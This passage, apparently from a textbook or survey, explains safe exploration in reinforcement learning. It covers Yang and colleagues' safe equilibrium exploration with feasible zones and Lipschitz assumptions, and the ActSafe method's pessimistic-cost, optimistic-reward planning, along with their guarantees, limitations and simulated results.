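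The agent starts with an uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for each action in each state. The list must include the true next state. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs from which the agent can stay safe, whichever listed next state is the true one. It is the state-action version of a controlled-invariant set without unsafe states.

Safe equilibrium exploration then repeats two steps:

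1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model, assuming the worst possible next states and the safest later actions.
2. Try every pair in the zone, record where it leads, and use the results to shorten the lists of possible next states outside the zone.

A shorter list can only make more pairs safe to try, and a larger zone can only provide more data. The zone and the model therefore depend on each other, but they don't oscillate as the policy and its risk do at the cliff edge. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never grows. In a finite system, the process reaches what they call an equilibrium after a finite number of rounds, when neither the zone nor the model can improve the other.

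The second step requires an assumption that connects places the agent has visited with places it has not. The zone is already the largest possible under the current model, so it can grow only if the agent rules out some next state for a pair outside the zone, but all the agent's data come from inside. Yang and colleagues assume that the system is Lipschitz continuous, meaning the distance between the next states of two pairs is at most $L$ times the distance between the pairs.

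For example, suppose a car must not exceed a speed of 12, and the agent has learned that braking from speed 10 reduces the speed to 8. It has never braked from speed 11. If $L=1$, the new speed must be between 7 and 9, where the agent already knows how to stay safe, so it can try braking from 11. If it knows only that $L$ is at most 5, the new speed could be anything from 3 to 13, so the agent must avoid speed 11.

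Ruling out every next state that the continuity assumption forbids is NP-hard in general, so the practical algorithm uses a simpler test. It removes a next state if that state is incompatible with every possible outcome of some other state-action pair. This may leave some impossible next states on the lists, which makes the agent more cautious but not less safe.

The researchers tested the algorithm on three small simulated systems with discrete states, and it never violated a constraint. For an object moving along a line, it found the whole zone that a planner with the true model would find. It found 95.8% of that zone for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum's remaining states may be impossible to reach safely with the available knowledge, or the simpler test may have stopped the zone from growing.

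The results depend heavily on what the agent knows at the start. In the experiment with the moving object, the true value of $L$ was 1.73, and the agent knew the exact effects of its actions in a small area around the resting point.

| Assumed $L$ | Radius of the known area | Rounds | Share of the true maximum zone found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 2 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 2 | 1.08% |
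| 1.73 | 1 | 2 | 0.44% |
| 1.73 | 0 | 1 | 0.04% |

Overestimating $L$ by 10% made almost no difference, but overestimating it by 16% stopped exploration almost immediately, so an equilibrium can be tiny. Underestimating $L$ is worse, because the agent may rule out the true next state and lose its safety guarantee. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the zone is large enough to be useful, without going below the true value. In practice, engineers do not know the true value, and a statistical estimate from recorded data could be too low.

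The experiments also assume that the agent can start from any state and try every pair in the zone. The practical algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of pairs, so larger systems would need neural networks in place of the lists. The proofs for finite systems do not cover the neural network version.

### Exploring where the model is uncertain

In a larger system, the agent cannot try everything in its safe zone and has to choose where to collect data. *ActSafe* (As et al., 2025) points out that reward alone is a poor guide for this choice. The best policy may lie outside the set of policies the agent currently knows to be safe, and an agent that only pursues reward has no reason to collect the data that would enlarge this set.

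ActSafe learns a model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, and treats every model within the uncertainty range as plausible. A policy is acceptable if its expected cost per episode is within the limit $d$ even under the worst plausible model. In the first stage, the agent ignores the task's reward and chooses the acceptable policy that visits the situations where predictions are most uncertain. The new data reduce the uncertainty there, which makes more policies acceptable. In the second stage, the agent pursues the task's reward.

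The practical version is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety. With $\mathcal Q$ for the set of plausible models, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f\in\mathcal Q}J_r(\pi,f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{f'\in\mathcal Q}J_c(\pi,f')\le d,$$

where $J_r(\pi,f)$ and $J_c(\pi,f')$ are the expected reward and cost of policy $\pi$ under the models $f$ and $f'$. The two models can differ. An unexplored corridor may count as a shortcut when the agent predicts its reward and as full of obstacles when it predicts its cost.

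As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses during learning has an expected cost within the limit. After enough episodes, the agent's final policy also earns close to the highest reward available among the policies it can safely reach from its starting policies. The idealised algorithm in this theorem chooses the final policy whose *worst* plausible reward is highest, so only the practical version is optimistic about the task's reward.

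The guarantee requires at least one policy that is known to be safe at the start, a known cost function, and dynamics that are smooth in a precise sense. It limits only the expected cost, so single episodes may exceed the limit. The number of episodes the theorem requires grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

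The first experiments used Gaussian processes, the statistical models that the theory covers, on a pendulum and a cart with a pole. ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the average prediction and ignored uncertainty incurred costs, as did an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe then earned somewhat less reward than either.

For tasks with camera images as input, ActSafe measures uncertainty as SOOPER does, by the disagreement within a group of neural networks. It approximates the worst plausible cost by adding a hand-chosen multiple of this disagreement to the predicted cost, so the theorem no longer applies. In three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, ActSafe exceeded the limit much less than three other methods. One of these, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward but had much higher costs.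 When the tasks gave reward only near the goal, ActSafe did far better than an agent that pursued reward from the beginning, and exceeded the limit only once.

Before these image-based tests, every agent collected data for 200,000 steps, about 4% of its training, without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this with a supervised start in a controlled setting, and say that a randomly initialised network cannot be expected to keep an agent safe without prior knowledge. On a real machine, an engineer would have to get this initial data elsewhere, for example from a simulator or from recordings of a controller that already works.
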